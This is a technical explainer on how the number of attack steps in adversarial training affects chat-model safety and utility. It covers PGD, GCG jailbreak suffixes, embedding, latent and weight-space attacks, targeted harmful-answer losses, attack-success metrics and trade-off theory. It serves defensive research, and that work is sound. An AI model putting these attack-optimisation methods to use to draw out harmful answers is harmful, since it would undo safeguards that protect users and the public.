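# How the number of attack steps in adversarial training changes a language model's safety and general ability

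## Attack steps, training updates and the measures of safety and ability

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model to behave well under deliberate interference. An automated attack searches for small changes that make the model misbehave, and the training procedure then corrects the model on those changed cases. Much of the early work concerned image classifiers, which can mislabel an image when its pixels shift by a few brightness levels, too little for a person to notice. Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as those for malware or bomb-making instructions, but users keep finding prompts ("jailbreaks") that get an answer anyway. Adversarial training is one defence against jailbreaks.

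The attack is a small optimisation that improves its disturbance one step at a time. The number of steps, K, is one of several settings that make the training gentler or harsher, and experimenters often change more than one of them at once.

### Two nested loops

The standard statement of the problem comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

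$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

In this formula, x is an input, such as a photograph, y is the correct output for it, and θ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. L is the loss, which is large when the model does badly at producing y. The perturbation δ is the attacker's change to the input, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make, typically every δ no longer than some attack radius ε. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The max is the loss under the most damaging permitted change to one example. The 𝔼 averages that loss over examples drawn from the data D, and the min means that training looks for weights that make the average as small as possible.

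In code, this becomes two nested loops. The inner loop keeps the weights fixed and searches for a bad δ, and each pass through it is one attack step. The outer loop then uses that δ to change the weights once, which is one training update.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large neural network, so the inner loop approximates it by projected gradient ascent. (The literature mostly writes PGD, for projected gradient descent, because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.) One attack step is

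$$\delta_{k+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(\delta_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta,\, x+\delta_k,\, y)\big)\Big)$$

where α is the step size, ∇ is the gradient and Π is the projection back into the radius. For CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8, α = 2 and K = 7, with pixel brightness on a scale up to 255. Follow a single pixel through that. The attack starts at a random point inside the radius, so suppose the pixel begins 3 levels brighter than in the original photograph. The computer runs the model on the altered image, then works backwards to find which direction of change in each pixel would raise the loss. For this pixel the answer is "brighter", so it moves by α to +5. The gradient at the new image gives the same answer and the pixel moves to +7. Another step would take it to +9, which is out of bounds, and the projection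 puts it back at +8. By now the rest of the image has changed too, and the next gradient may well point the other way and bring the pixel down to +6. After seven such steps the inner loop stops. The training procedure computes the loss on the attacked image, this time takes the gradient with respect to the weights, and updates them. Then it discards the perturbation and moves on to the next batch.

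The effect of projection depends on how length is measured. If the radius limits each coordinate separately (the ℓ∞ norm), projection clips each coordinate, as in the pixel example. Under a limit on Euclidean length (the ℓ2 norm), it shrinks the whole vector to length ε. With K = 1, α = ε and the unaltered input as the starting point, the procedure reduces to an older attack, the fast gradient sign method. K steps of size α can move the input only a limited distance, so K means little without α and ε.

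The weight update at the attacked input treats δ as a constant, even though the best δ depends on θ. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, which shows that for a smooth loss, the gradient at an exact inner maximum points the right way for reducing the worst-case loss. They acknowledge that neither condition holds here, because their networks are not smooth everywhere and seven steps of ascent find only an approximate maximum. They use experiments to support the shortcut in practice.

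### What the attack may change

Pixels are numbers, so an attack can easily change them by small amounts. Text is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), which can't be adjusted gradually in the same way. Researchers have worked around this in several ways.

The attack most similar to the image attack works on embeddings, the vectors into which a language model converts tokens. It adds a small vector to each embedding. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) limits the ℓ2 length of each added vector and sets the limit relative to the average size of the model's embeddings. The resulting vectors generally don't correspond to actual words, so a user could never type this attack. It therefore counts as a continuous attack, and anyone training with it has to hope that the robustness carries over to real text.

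Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs activations, the intermediate vectors that pass from layer to layer, rather than embeddings. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, settled on perturbing four evenly spaced layers at once, each with its own radius. Their attack perturbs only the prompt positions, because the attack and the model are trained towards different answers to the prompt. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, apply the same scheme to text classifiers, with a loss on both the attacked and the unattacked input.

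A token attack searches for text that a user could type, most often a suffix to append to a harmful request. This is a combinatorial problem. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ different 20-token suffixes. The standard search method is GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. At each step, it uses gradients to shortlist promising token swaps, runs the model on a sample of the swapped suffixes, and continues from the best one. The suffix length limits the attacker, and there is no radius in the earlier sense.

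A GCG step also takes far more computation than a step in embedding space. Xhonneux and colleagues count one forward and one backward pass through the model for an embedding step, and 513 forward passes and one backward pass for a GCG step with 512 candidates, which is 257 times as many passes. Five attack steps in one paper and ten in another may therefore be barely comparable.

The remaining target is the model's own weights. This attack simulates someone who downloads an open model and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on harmful examples. The perturbation δ is added to the weights θ, and the inner problem is to find the δ that most increases the loss L(θ + δ, x, y). Methods differ in how they limit δ. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (September 2026) takes a single step of fixed length. It computes the gradient of the harmful loss, moves the weights a distance ε along it, and measures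 the gradient again. A large difference between the two gradients means a small harmful update would make quick progress, and the method adds that difference, scaled, to the ordinary safety gradient. PATCHER, the method of *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), has no fixed radius. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for many steps and uses the total change in the weights as δ. More steps can therefore enlarge the attack, whereas with a fixed radius they can only search the same space more thoroughly.

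### Aiming at a harmful answer

An attack on an image classifier usually succeeds with any wrong label. It raises the loss on the right answer and does not care where the model ends up, which makes it untargeted. For a chat model that is a poor description of the threat. An attack that turns a refusal into gibberish has achieved nothing for the person who wanted instructions. So the usual form for chat models is targeted: the designer writes down a harmful prompt x and the start of a harmful answer ŷ, and the attack looks for the permitted change that makes ŷ most probable,

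$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\delta\in S}\; \log f_{\theta}(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta)$$

with f standing for the probability that the model assigns to an answer. The steps are those of projected gradient ascent as before, except that they climb the log-probability of ŷ.

The model then trains on a sum of three losses:

$$\underbrace{-\,w_t\log f_{\theta}(y\mid x+\delta^{*})}_{\text{toward}}\;+\;\underbrace{w_a\log f_{\theta}(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta^{*})}_{\text{away}}\;-\;\underbrace{w_r\log f_{\theta}(y_u\mid x_u)}_{\text{retain}}$$

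The toward loss rewards the safe answer y, which for Xhonneux and colleagues is always "Sorry, I can't do that." The away loss penalises the harmful answer. Both apply under attack. The retain loss trains on ordinary prompts x_u with helpful answers y_u, without any attack, so that the model does not learn to refuse every request. The w's are weights that the designer picks. CAT, one of the two methods that Xhonneux and colleagues propose, combines these losses with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 1 and uses seven ordinary examples for every harmful one.

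The away loss is the most troublesome of the three losses because the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss by making an already unlikely answer even less likely. In work on weight attacks, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) similarly warns that maximising an attacker's cross-entropy loss can make training diverge, and it gives the defender a separate loss instead of the attacker's with the sign flipped. CAT keeps the plain logarithm but sets a floor on the term, −5 for most of its models. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, and Sheshadri and colleagues instead use −log(1 − f(ŷ)), which flattens out near zero as the harmful answer becomes improbable.

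For some models, Sheshadri and colleagues also change the retain loss, replacing the helpful answers with a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's predictions on harmless prompts have drifted from those of a frozen copy of the original. CAPO, the other method of Xhonneux and colleagues, drops the ordinary data and uses a preference loss, (h − 1/(2β))². Here h is how much more the attacked model favours refusal over the harmful answer, in log-probability, than the original model does without an attack. With β = 0.25, the loss is lowest at h = 2 and rises equally on either side, so training stops pushing h higher once it reaches 2.

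In the original objective, the attack and the training push the same quantity in opposite directions. In the targeted form, this is true only of the away term. The toward loss concerns the safe answer, which this attack is not directly optimized to suppress, and the retain loss involves no attack. The idea of training a model against its worst case, and the theorem behind it, therefore apply only partly to chat models.

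### Four numbers that are not the same

"More adversarial training" could mean at least four different things.

K is the number of steps the inner loop runs in each attack before the weights change. Doubling K does not change the number of weight updates, but it adds a lot of computation. In the LAT set-up of He and colleagues, an 8-step inner attack already accounts for about two-thirds of the computation.

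A training update is one change to the model's weights. CAT makes 780 updates and CAPO makes 360, both with K = 10 attack steps. Too many updates can over-train a model even when K is modest, and a reader could wrongly blame the attack steps.

The designer also chooses how many rounds of new attacks to collect. In the textbook version, every batch gets a new attack, so the number of rounds equals the number of updates. The two numbers differ when attacks take too much compute to repeat for every batch. As Mazeika and colleagues recount, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) trained a model on a fixed set of harmful prompts, and Ge and colleagues (2023) generated new prompts four times during training. PATCHER computes one attack and reuses it for several updates.

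The evaluator attacks the finished model, so the number of steps in that attack does not affect the weights. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR10 network against 7-step attacks and used 20 steps in the hardest test they reported. A model can withstand a short attack but fail against a longer one, so a robustness figure is hard to interpret without the number of evaluation steps.

Mazeika and colleagues introduced the training method R2D2 with HarmBench. GCG took 20 minutes to produce one attack on a model with 7 billion weights, which is far too slow to repeat before every training update. R2D2 therefore keeps a pool of 180 half-finished attacks and improves a few of them before each update.

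| Count | R2D2 | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Attack steps per attack | 5 GCG steps on each of 8 attacks drawn from the pool | T_train fine-tuning steps |
| Training updates | 500 | M × k |
| Rounds of new attacks | 20% of the pool restarts every 50 updates | M |
| Evaluator's steps | Whatever the tester chooses | T_test |

The 5 GCG steps in that table understate how much an attack can be optimized, because the pool of attacks persists between updates. An attack that escaped every restart would receive about 110 steps over the run (500 updates × 8 draws ÷ 180 attacks × 5 steps). The figure of 500 updates is also uncertain, since Xhonneux and colleagues list 2,000 iterations for R2D2 in their compute comparison. The symbols in the pseudocode don't identify the number of attack steps either. In R2D2's, K is the percentage of the pool that restarts, and in PATCHER's, α is a loss weight and k counts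 updates.

### Measuring safety and ability

The usual measure of safety is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully when attacked. A low ASR means the model resists that particular attack, but not necessarily others.

The attack success rate (ASR) depends heavily on how answers are judged harmful, so figures from different judges should not be ranked together. In 2023 the convention was to search the answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", "As an AI" or "illegal", and to count the attack as successful if none appeared. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* followed this convention, which counts a page of nonsense as a successful attack and a working recipe as a refusal if it mentions that the recipe is illegal. Mazeika and colleagues instead trained a language model as the judge. It counts any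 clear attempt at the harmful task, even an incompetent one, so a model does not score as safe merely because it lacks the ability to do the task well. Judges of this kind also make mistakes. Sheshadri and colleagues, who used a different one, checked some answers by hand and estimated that in some cases most of the "successful" attacks might be false positives.

For utility, meaning performance on ordinary tasks, three measures recur.

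MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. A high score means the model still has its factual knowledge and can use it. Each question has four options, so guessing would give a score near 25%.

MT-Bench tests conversation. The model answers open-ended questions, and a stronger language model grades the answers, normally from 1 to 10, though some papers rescale the scores to 0 to 1. High scores mean fluent, relevant and useful replies, so a falling score means the model is getting worse at chat, regardless of its MMLU score.

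Compliance is the share of harmless requests that the model answers, so a low value means over-refusal. The test is most informative when the harmless requests resemble harmful ones, so Sheshadri and colleagues had GPT-4 write benign requests in the style of their harmful set. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 prompts for the same purpose, including "Tell me how to kill a linux process", and checked the replies by hand. With 40 prompts, each refusal lowers the score by 2.5 points. High compliance is a good result only alongside a low ASR, because a model with no safeguards would score 100%. Compliance also needs a separate test because the usual way of running MMLU can miss refusals completely.

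## What theory says about adding attack steps

The simplest case has a single number to attack. Suppose the perturbation δ starts at 0, the loss rises in a straight line as δ grows, and every attack step has the same length α. The gradient points the same way at every step, so after K steps the attack has moved

$$\delta_K = \min(K\alpha,\ \varepsilon).$$

With ε = 1 and α = 0.25, the attack reaches the edge of its radius on the fourth step. A fifth step would take it to 1.25, but projection puts it back at 1, so an attack with K = 400 ends where one with K = 4 does. Without a radius, K and α alone set the strength of the attack, and 400 steps go a hundred times as far as 4.

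This arithmetic gives a first check on published settings. An attack that starts at a random point inside the radius may start at one edge and need 2ε/α steps to reach the other. Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8, α = 2 and K = 7, which is one step too few in the worst case, since seven steps from −8 reach only +6. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, train chat models with an attack that starts at zero and uses ε = 0.05, α = 0.01 and K = 10. If the gradient always pointed the same way, five steps would reach the edge and the other five would do nothing. In a real model the gradient changes direction as the perturbation moves, so the later steps can move it along the edge to a more damaging point.

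Now give the loss a peak inside the radius, at δ*, with curvature c:

$$L(\delta) = L^{*} - \tfrac{c}{2}(\delta-\delta^{*})^2 .$$

The gradient shrinks as the attack nears the peak. If each step is α times the gradient, the remaining distance obeys

$$\delta_{k+1}-\delta^{*} = (1-\alpha c)(\delta_k-\delta^{*}).$$

With αc = 0.5, each step halves the distance to the peak. The shortfall in loss is proportional to the square of that distance, so each step cuts it to a quarter. One step therefore closes 75% of the gap, two close 94% and four close 99.6%. If αc is above 1, each step overshoots the peak, and if it is above 2, each step ends further from the peak than it started.

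Steps of fixed length behave worse near a peak because they don't get shorter as the gradient shrinks. The table shows how the positions of three attacks change with ε = 1. The fixed steps have length 0.25, and the proportional steps have αc = 0.5.

| Attack steps K | Straight-line loss, fixed steps | Peak at 0.6, proportional steps | Peak at 0.6, fixed steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
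| 1 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

In the last column, the third step weakens the attack. More steps of that size would never bring it closer than 0.1 to the peak, but shorter steps would.

Experiments on image classifiers give this picture some support. In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) trained networks on CIFAR10 with steps of ε/6 and varied K from 10 to 40. The trained models were about equally robust. Twelve steps of that size can cross the whole permitted range in a straight line, so most of these settings had more steps than they needed to cross it. Step size mattered more. With K fixed at 20, steps of ε/2 or ε/4 produced the most robust models and steps of ε/8 the least robust, even though twenty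 steps of ε/8 can also cross the range. The straight-line rule therefore predicts whether an attack has enough steps to cross the range, but not which attack trains the most robust model.

### What an inaccurate attack does to training

A weak attack can do worse than teach too little. Take a made-up loss with one weight θ,

$$L(\theta,\delta) = 1+\theta(\delta-0.5),$$

and set θ = 1, with ε = 1 and α = 0.25 as before. The worst perturbation is δ = 1. The loss there is 1.5 and its gradient with respect to θ is +0.5, so training ought to lower θ. A one-step attack only gets to δ = 0.25, where the gradient is −0.25, and the update raises θ instead. Suppose θ goes to 1.25. The loss under the one-step attack drops from 0.75 to 0.69, which looks like progress, while the true worst-case loss rises from 1.5 to 1.63. With K = 2 the gradient is zero and training stands still. K = 3 gives the right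 direction, K = 4 the right size, and from there on nothing changes.

Wang and colleagues measure how far an attack is from finished with a quantity they call FOSC, for first-order stationary condition:

$$c(x_k)=\max_{x\in S}\ \langle x-x_k,\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x_k)\rangle .$$

Here S is the set of permitted inputs and x_k is the attacked input after k steps. FOSC is how much more the attack could raise the loss within the radius if the loss kept its current slope. In the made-up example with θ = 1, FOSC after K steps is 1 − 0.25K, which reaches zero at the fourth step. A FOSC of zero doesn't prove that the attack found the highest loss, since it may have stopped at a lower local maximum.

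Their main theorem connects this measure to the outer loop. Let τ be the largest FOSC that the training procedure tolerates and T the number of training updates. Then

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb E\,\|\nabla L_S(\theta_t)\|^2\ \le\ 4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{L\Delta}{T}}\;+\;\frac{2L_{\theta x}^2\,\tau}{\mu}.$$

The left side is the average squared gradient of the true worst-case loss, which would be zero once training had settled. On the right, σ measures the noise from training on small batches, Δ is how far the loss could fall from its starting value, and L is a smoothness constant. The first term on the right shrinks as training goes on. The second term does not contain T, the number of training updates, so only a more accurate attack can reduce it.

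The second term relies on the theorem's assumption that, within the radius, the loss is a single dome with curvature of at least μ. On such a dome, the squared distance between an attack with FOSC of at most τ and the true worst case is at most τ/μ. The weight gradient changes by at most L_θx per unit of distance, so using this attack instead of the worst case causes a squared gradient error of at most L_θx²τ/μ. Together with the quadratic example, this bound implies that the first few attack steps remove most of the gradient error, and that the remaining obstacle is then more likely to be the noise and length of training.

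*Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* (2020) derives a related bound, with a separate term for an attacker limited to finitely many iterations. In its theorem, training uses the attack iterate with the smallest gradient, which would avoid the overshoot in the last column of the table. PATCHER's theory includes a comparable bound on gradient error for simulated fine-tuning.

The dome-shaped loss is a strong assumption. Even the straight-line loss violates it, with μ = 0. The bound is then infinite, although four steps solve the attack exactly. The formula is unsuitable for picking K for a real network, but the mechanism does not depend on the exact constants.

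A model trained against weak attacks can also learn to make them fail without removing the underlying weakness. Training lowers the loss only at the points the attack reaches. In one dimension, a single step of length ε from the original input always lands at +ε or −ε, so a model can learn a low loss at those two points and keep a high peak at 0.6ε. It can also learn a loss so flat or irregular near the original input that the first gradient gives no useful direction. Image researchers saw this kind of failure when they trained against one-step attacks. Adding steps makes it less likely, because the gradients would have to mislead the attack along its whole path.

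Wang and colleagues found that replacing the attack with a one-step version for the first 20 of 120 passes through the data made the finished model more robust. They then built a schedule that lowers the FOSC required of the attack as training proceeds. On a small network, it raised accuracy on unattacked images from 66.3% to 72.2%, and accuracy under a 20-step attack from 40.0% to 42.4%. An older schedule that raises K during training gained as much on unattacked images (72.4%) but almost nothing under attack (40.1%). But on a much larger network, that step-count schedule had only 77.4% accuracy on unattacked images, against 87.3% for ordinary adversarial training. The theorem doesn't predict any of this, because a more accurate attack never makes its bound worse. Wang and colleagues conjecture that very hard examples early in training interfere with learning basic features.

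### Whether robustness has to cost accuracy

In the theory covered so far, the only downside of more attack steps is extra computation. Theorists have also studied whether a model that withstands attacks must be worse at its ordinary task, no matter how well the attack and the training work.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, prove that robustness and accuracy must conflict in a classification task they constructed. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, and one sturdy feature equals the label 95% of the time. There are also d fragile features, each a noisy number with a mean of η times the label and a standard deviation of 1. If d = 10,000 and η = 0.04, a single fragile feature is nearly worthless, but averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation to 0.01. The mean is then four standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so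 the sign of the average gives the right label more than 99.99% of the time. If an attacker shifts every feature by ε = 0.08 away from the label, the mean moves from 0.04 on the correct side of zero to 0.04 on the wrong side, and a classifier that uses the average is almost always wrong. The sturdy feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.08 doesn't change its sign, which still gives the right label 95% of the time.

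Any classifier with error rate e on ordinary data has an accuracy of at most 19e under this attack (19 is 0.95/0.05), so one that is right 99% of the time on ordinary data is right at most 19% of the time under attack. This is because attacked examples with label +1 and a correct sturdy feature have the same distribution as ordinary examples with label −1 and a wrong sturdy feature, so more data doesn't help tell them apart. To get those rare ordinary examples right, a classifier has to get the attacked ones wrong. On this task, adversarial training makes a linear classifier ignore the fragile features, and its accuracy is then 95% with or without the attack.

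Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from an identity:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}} .$$

"Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" divides robust error, the share of examples that an attacker can make a classifier get wrong, into two parts. Natural error is the share the classifier gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error is the share it gets right but that lies within the attack distance ε of its decision boundary. In the paper's example, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label switches every ε. A perfect classifier has no natural error, but every input lies within ε of a switch, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same label is wrong half the time, but no attack can change its answer, so its robust error is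 50%. (The counterpart among chat models would be one that refuses every request.) The paper's training method, TRADES, weights the two kinds of error so that the designer can choose a balance between these extremes.

The identity alone does not force a trade-off, because boundary error can fall while natural error stays the same. The conflict in both examples comes from the data, and critics have asked whether real data look like that. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attacker of Tsipras and colleagues doesn't produce proper adversarial examples. Once the shift has reversed the fragile features, the evidence favours the other label, so a classifier that chooses that label is arguably not making a mistake. For photographs, whether this objection applies depends on the radius, because the label has not changed if a person still sees a cat after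 the change.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) concludes that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is "not intrinsic" for neural networks on image classification. If images of different classes are more than 2ε apart and an attacker can move each image by at most ε, the regions the attacker can reach do not overlap, so a classifier can in principle give the same answer throughout each region. Common image datasets are separated this way, so the loss of accuracy would come from the training methods.

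However, separation in a dataset is weaker evidence than it seems that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Two random examples from the task of Tsipras and colleagues, with 10,000 fragile features, will almost certainly differ by several units in at least one feature. The radius is only 0.08, so any dataset drawn from the task would pass the separation test. Yet no classifier is both accurate and robust on new examples from that task. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* acknowledges that its results do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the underlying distribution. Its finding that real images need not force a trade-off does not establish that training could avoid one.

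Another explanation is limited data. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) studies linear regression without noise, where one predictor is perfect both with and without attacks. Adding attacked examples with correct labels can still raise the error on ordinary inputs, because many predictors fit a small training set and the extra examples can shift the fit towards a worse one. The remedy is robust self-training, in which a normally trained model labels a large set of unlabelled inputs and the robust model learns to agree with those labels while resisting the attack. In this setting, the method provably improves robustness without raising the ordinary error. The retain loss that Sheshadri and colleagues apply to some chat models works on a similar principle, penalising drift from a frozen copy of the original model.

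The amount of training data can't fully explain the loss of accuracy on images. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when they had few training images, most clearly on handwritten digits, and reduced it on the full datasets. The schedule of Wang and colleagues recovered six points of accuracy on the small network with the same radius and the same maximum K, which suggests that the training procedure also matters. If the radius is so large that inputs needing different answers become indistinguishable, some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Below that radius, the evidence suggests that the loss depends on how the model is trained and on what data.

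None of these arguments for or against a trade-off involves K. They concern the radius and assume that the attacker finds the worst point inside it. K matters because it affects how much of the radius the attack uses. For example, when the averaging classifier above is attacked in steps of 0.02, its accuracy is 98% after one step, 50% after two, 2% after three and practically zero after four. The fourth step brings the attack to the full radius, ε = 0.08, and forty more steps change nothing. Until the attack reaches the full radius, raising K is much like raising the radius, so the trade-off theory applies. After that, the theory gives no reason to expect more steps to reduce accuracy.

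### A solvable model of continuous attacks

Continuous attacks perturb a language model's embeddings in ways that no user could reproduce by typing. Fu and Wang explain why training on these perturbations should still protect against text attacks, though only for a drastically simplified transformer. They use the theory of in-context learning, which is a model's ability to pick up a rule from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights.

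The prompt in their model contains N worked examples, pairs of a vector x and a number y that all follow the same hidden linear rule, and then a query x for which the model must predict y. The rule changes from prompt to prompt. During training, the attack adds a vector of length at most ε to the embedding of each worked example. At test time a different attack alters the last M examples before they are embedded, by up to ρ each, which stands in for a jailbreak suffix. The proof replaces the inner maximum with an upper bound that has an explicit formula, finds the weights that minimise that bound, and then limits their error under the test attack:

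$$R_{\text{adv}} \le O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1).$$

The σ's are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions. Because the training radius ε is in the denominator, increasing it lowers the bound on error under an attack in the input space. K does not appear because the formula replaces the inner loop. In effect, the model trains against an attack at least as strong as a perfect one, and the theorem gives no information about how many steps a real attack needs.

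How the model becomes robust is less encouraging. Take the one-dimensional version of their solution, with very many worked examples, inputs of variance 1 and an embedding that multiplies each input by s. The trained model's prediction is then the correct answer times

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+\varepsilon^2}.$$

When s = 1, the prediction is exact with no attack in training, half the correct answer with ε = 1, and a tenth of it with ε = 3. The model gets harder to manipulate because its output depends less on its prompt. The bound's O(1) term equals the total variance of the inputs, which is twice the error of a model that always predicts zero. The bound therefore never drops low enough to separate a useful robust model from one whose output doesn't depend on the prompt at all.

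The proof also assumes that the model has one attention layer without the usual nonlinearity, the inputs are Gaussian, the weights start from a special configuration, and the embedding has no more dimensions than the input. It treats a term containing the embedding matrix as constant, although training is supposed to adjust that matrix. In the one-dimensional case, training could enlarge s until ε no longer mattered. The result is therefore most reliable for a fixed embedding.

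Fu, Ding and Wang (2025) had already proved a bound for a similar linear transformer in *"Short-Length" Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend "Long-Length" Jailbreak Attacks*. The bound depends on √M_test/M_train, where M_test and M_train are the numbers of worked examples attacked at test time and in training, not the numbers of attack steps. The counterpart in a chat model is the length of the suffix, so if the attack suffix is four times as long, the training suffixes need to be only twice as long.

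### How much carries over to chat models

Fu and Wang also varied the radius from 0 to 0.1 on real chat models trained with CAT, the method of Xhonneux and colleagues, but they did not vary the number of steps, K. On Vicuna-7B, utility fell quickly as the radius grew, as one would expect from both the trade-off arguments and the shrinking prediction. The attack took ten steps of 0.01, which can just reach a radius of 0.1, so it had enough steps for every radius they tried.

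Their method, ER-CAT, adds a penalty on the spread of the singular values. They measured utility as the share of comparisons in which the model's answers beat those of an older reference model, corrected for length. On Vicuna-7B, utility rose from 37% under CAT to 65% under ER-CAT at the same radius and the same K, while the success rate of GCG attacks rose only from 12.6% to 16.4%. ER-CAT also cut the weight on the safety losses from 0.5 to 0.1, so the gain can't be attributed to the penalty alone. This weakens the support the result seems to give to those who blame training methods for the lost ability. On an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, switching from CAT to ER-CAT reduced utility from 46% to 30%.

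The bound on gradient error applies only partly to a targeted attack, because such an attack directly opposes only the away loss. Extra steps can bring the attack closer to the perturbation that makes the harmful answer most probable, which need not be the one that makes refusal least likely. Diminishing returns probably do carry over, for a reason that doesn't apply to the quadratic example: the attack increases a log-probability, which can't exceed zero. If the harmful answer starts with a probability of one in a thousand, raising it to 0.9 adds nearly 7 to the log-probability, and all remaining steps together can add only about 0.1.

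Accuracy also has a different meaning for chat models. A classifier's accuracy and robustness concern the same inputs, whereas attacks on a chat model perturb harmful requests and its utility depends mostly on other prompts. The trade-off arguments therefore fit over-refusal best. Training teaches the model to refuse in a region around each harmful request, so it may also refuse a harmless request in that region, such as one about killing a Linux process. The radius determines which harmless requests are at risk, and the number of attack steps, K, affects how much of the region training reaches. A drop in MMLU scores is harder to derive from these arguments, because a history question is far from a request for a bomb recipe. If more attack steps damage factual knowledge, they more likely do so by changing the size and direction of the weight updates, which these theories leave out.

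## Earlier experiments on image and text classifiers

Researchers first measured the effects of attack steps on trained models in image classifiers. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR10 with 7-step attacks. It classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Its accuracy was 50.0% under a 7-step attack and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they trained with 40-step attacks, and accuracy on unaltered digits was only slightly lower than with ordinary training, at 98.8% compared with 99.2%. Accuracy was 89.3% under 100-step attacks with 20 restarts.

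They also tracked the attack's loss on a fixed network. It rose quickly and levelled off after a small number of steps. They then restarted the attack 100,000 times from random points around each of several images. The final losses were nearly the same every time, although the perturbations pointed in almost unrelated directions. This fits the diminishing returns that theory predicts, but experiments on a fixed network can't show how thousands of updates against a stronger attack would change the weights.

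Very small networks trained against the multi-step attack ended up giving the same label to every image, even though networks of the same size became accurate with ordinary training. The text experiments below don't test this, because they all start from capable pre-trained models.

### From 1 to 16 attack steps

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, varied K directly. They trained a network with 36 million weights on CIFAR10 with a radius of 8 brightness levels, first on the standard images alone and then with 500,000 extra images labelled by an ordinary classifier. They tested the networks with attacks of 100 to 200 steps and several restarts. In the table, clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered images, and step sizes are in brightness levels.

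| K | Step size | K × step size | Clean | Attacked | Clean, extra images | Attacked, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 70.3% | 33.5% | 76.6% | 41.8% |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 87.8% | 47.8% | 92.3% | 53.9% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 10 | 88.0% | 47.9% | 91.8% | 55.5% |
| 8 | 1.8 | 14 | 86.3% | 50.1% | 91.0% | 57.9% |
| 10 | 1.8 | 18 | 84.9% | 50.8% | 90.9% | 58.4% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 29 | 85.9% | 51.3% | 90.7% | 58.9% |

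For the standard images, Gowal and colleagues report that attacked accuracy rose 2.59 points from 4 to 8 steps, 0.75 from 8 to 10 and 0.51 from 10 to 16. (Their tabulated results give 2.14 for the first gain.) The last six steps added an average of less than a tenth of a point each. An update with K = 16 needs 17 forward and backward passes through the network, about 55% more computation than the 11 passes needed with K = 10.

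The largest of these gains is hard to interpret because the step size changed along with K. Up to K = 4, the attack could move 10 levels in total, regardless of the number of steps. From K = 8 onwards, the step size was fixed, so the total distance grew with K. Crossing the whole permitted range takes 16 levels, so going from 4 to 8 steps gave the attack more reach as well as a finer search. Going from 2 to 4 steps only made the search finer, which added 0.2 points on the standard images and 1.6 with the extra ones. The comparison between 8, 10 and 16 steps is the cleanest because only K changed.

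Those differences are small enough for noise to matter. The K = 10 results average ten runs, whose accuracy under attack on the standard images varied by about 0.23 points, while each other result is from the better of two runs. The gain from 10 to 16 steps is probably real, since it appears both with and without the extra images. But Gowal and colleagues used K = 10 for their other experiments and wrote that more steps brought no significant improvement.

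Clean accuracy tended to fall as K rose above 2. With the extra images, it fell steadily from 92.3% to 90.7%, while attacked accuracy rose by 4.9 points. On the standard images, clean accuracy fell by 1.9 points and attacked accuracy rose by 3.6, but the clean figures were erratic and varied by 1.2 points between runs at K = 10.

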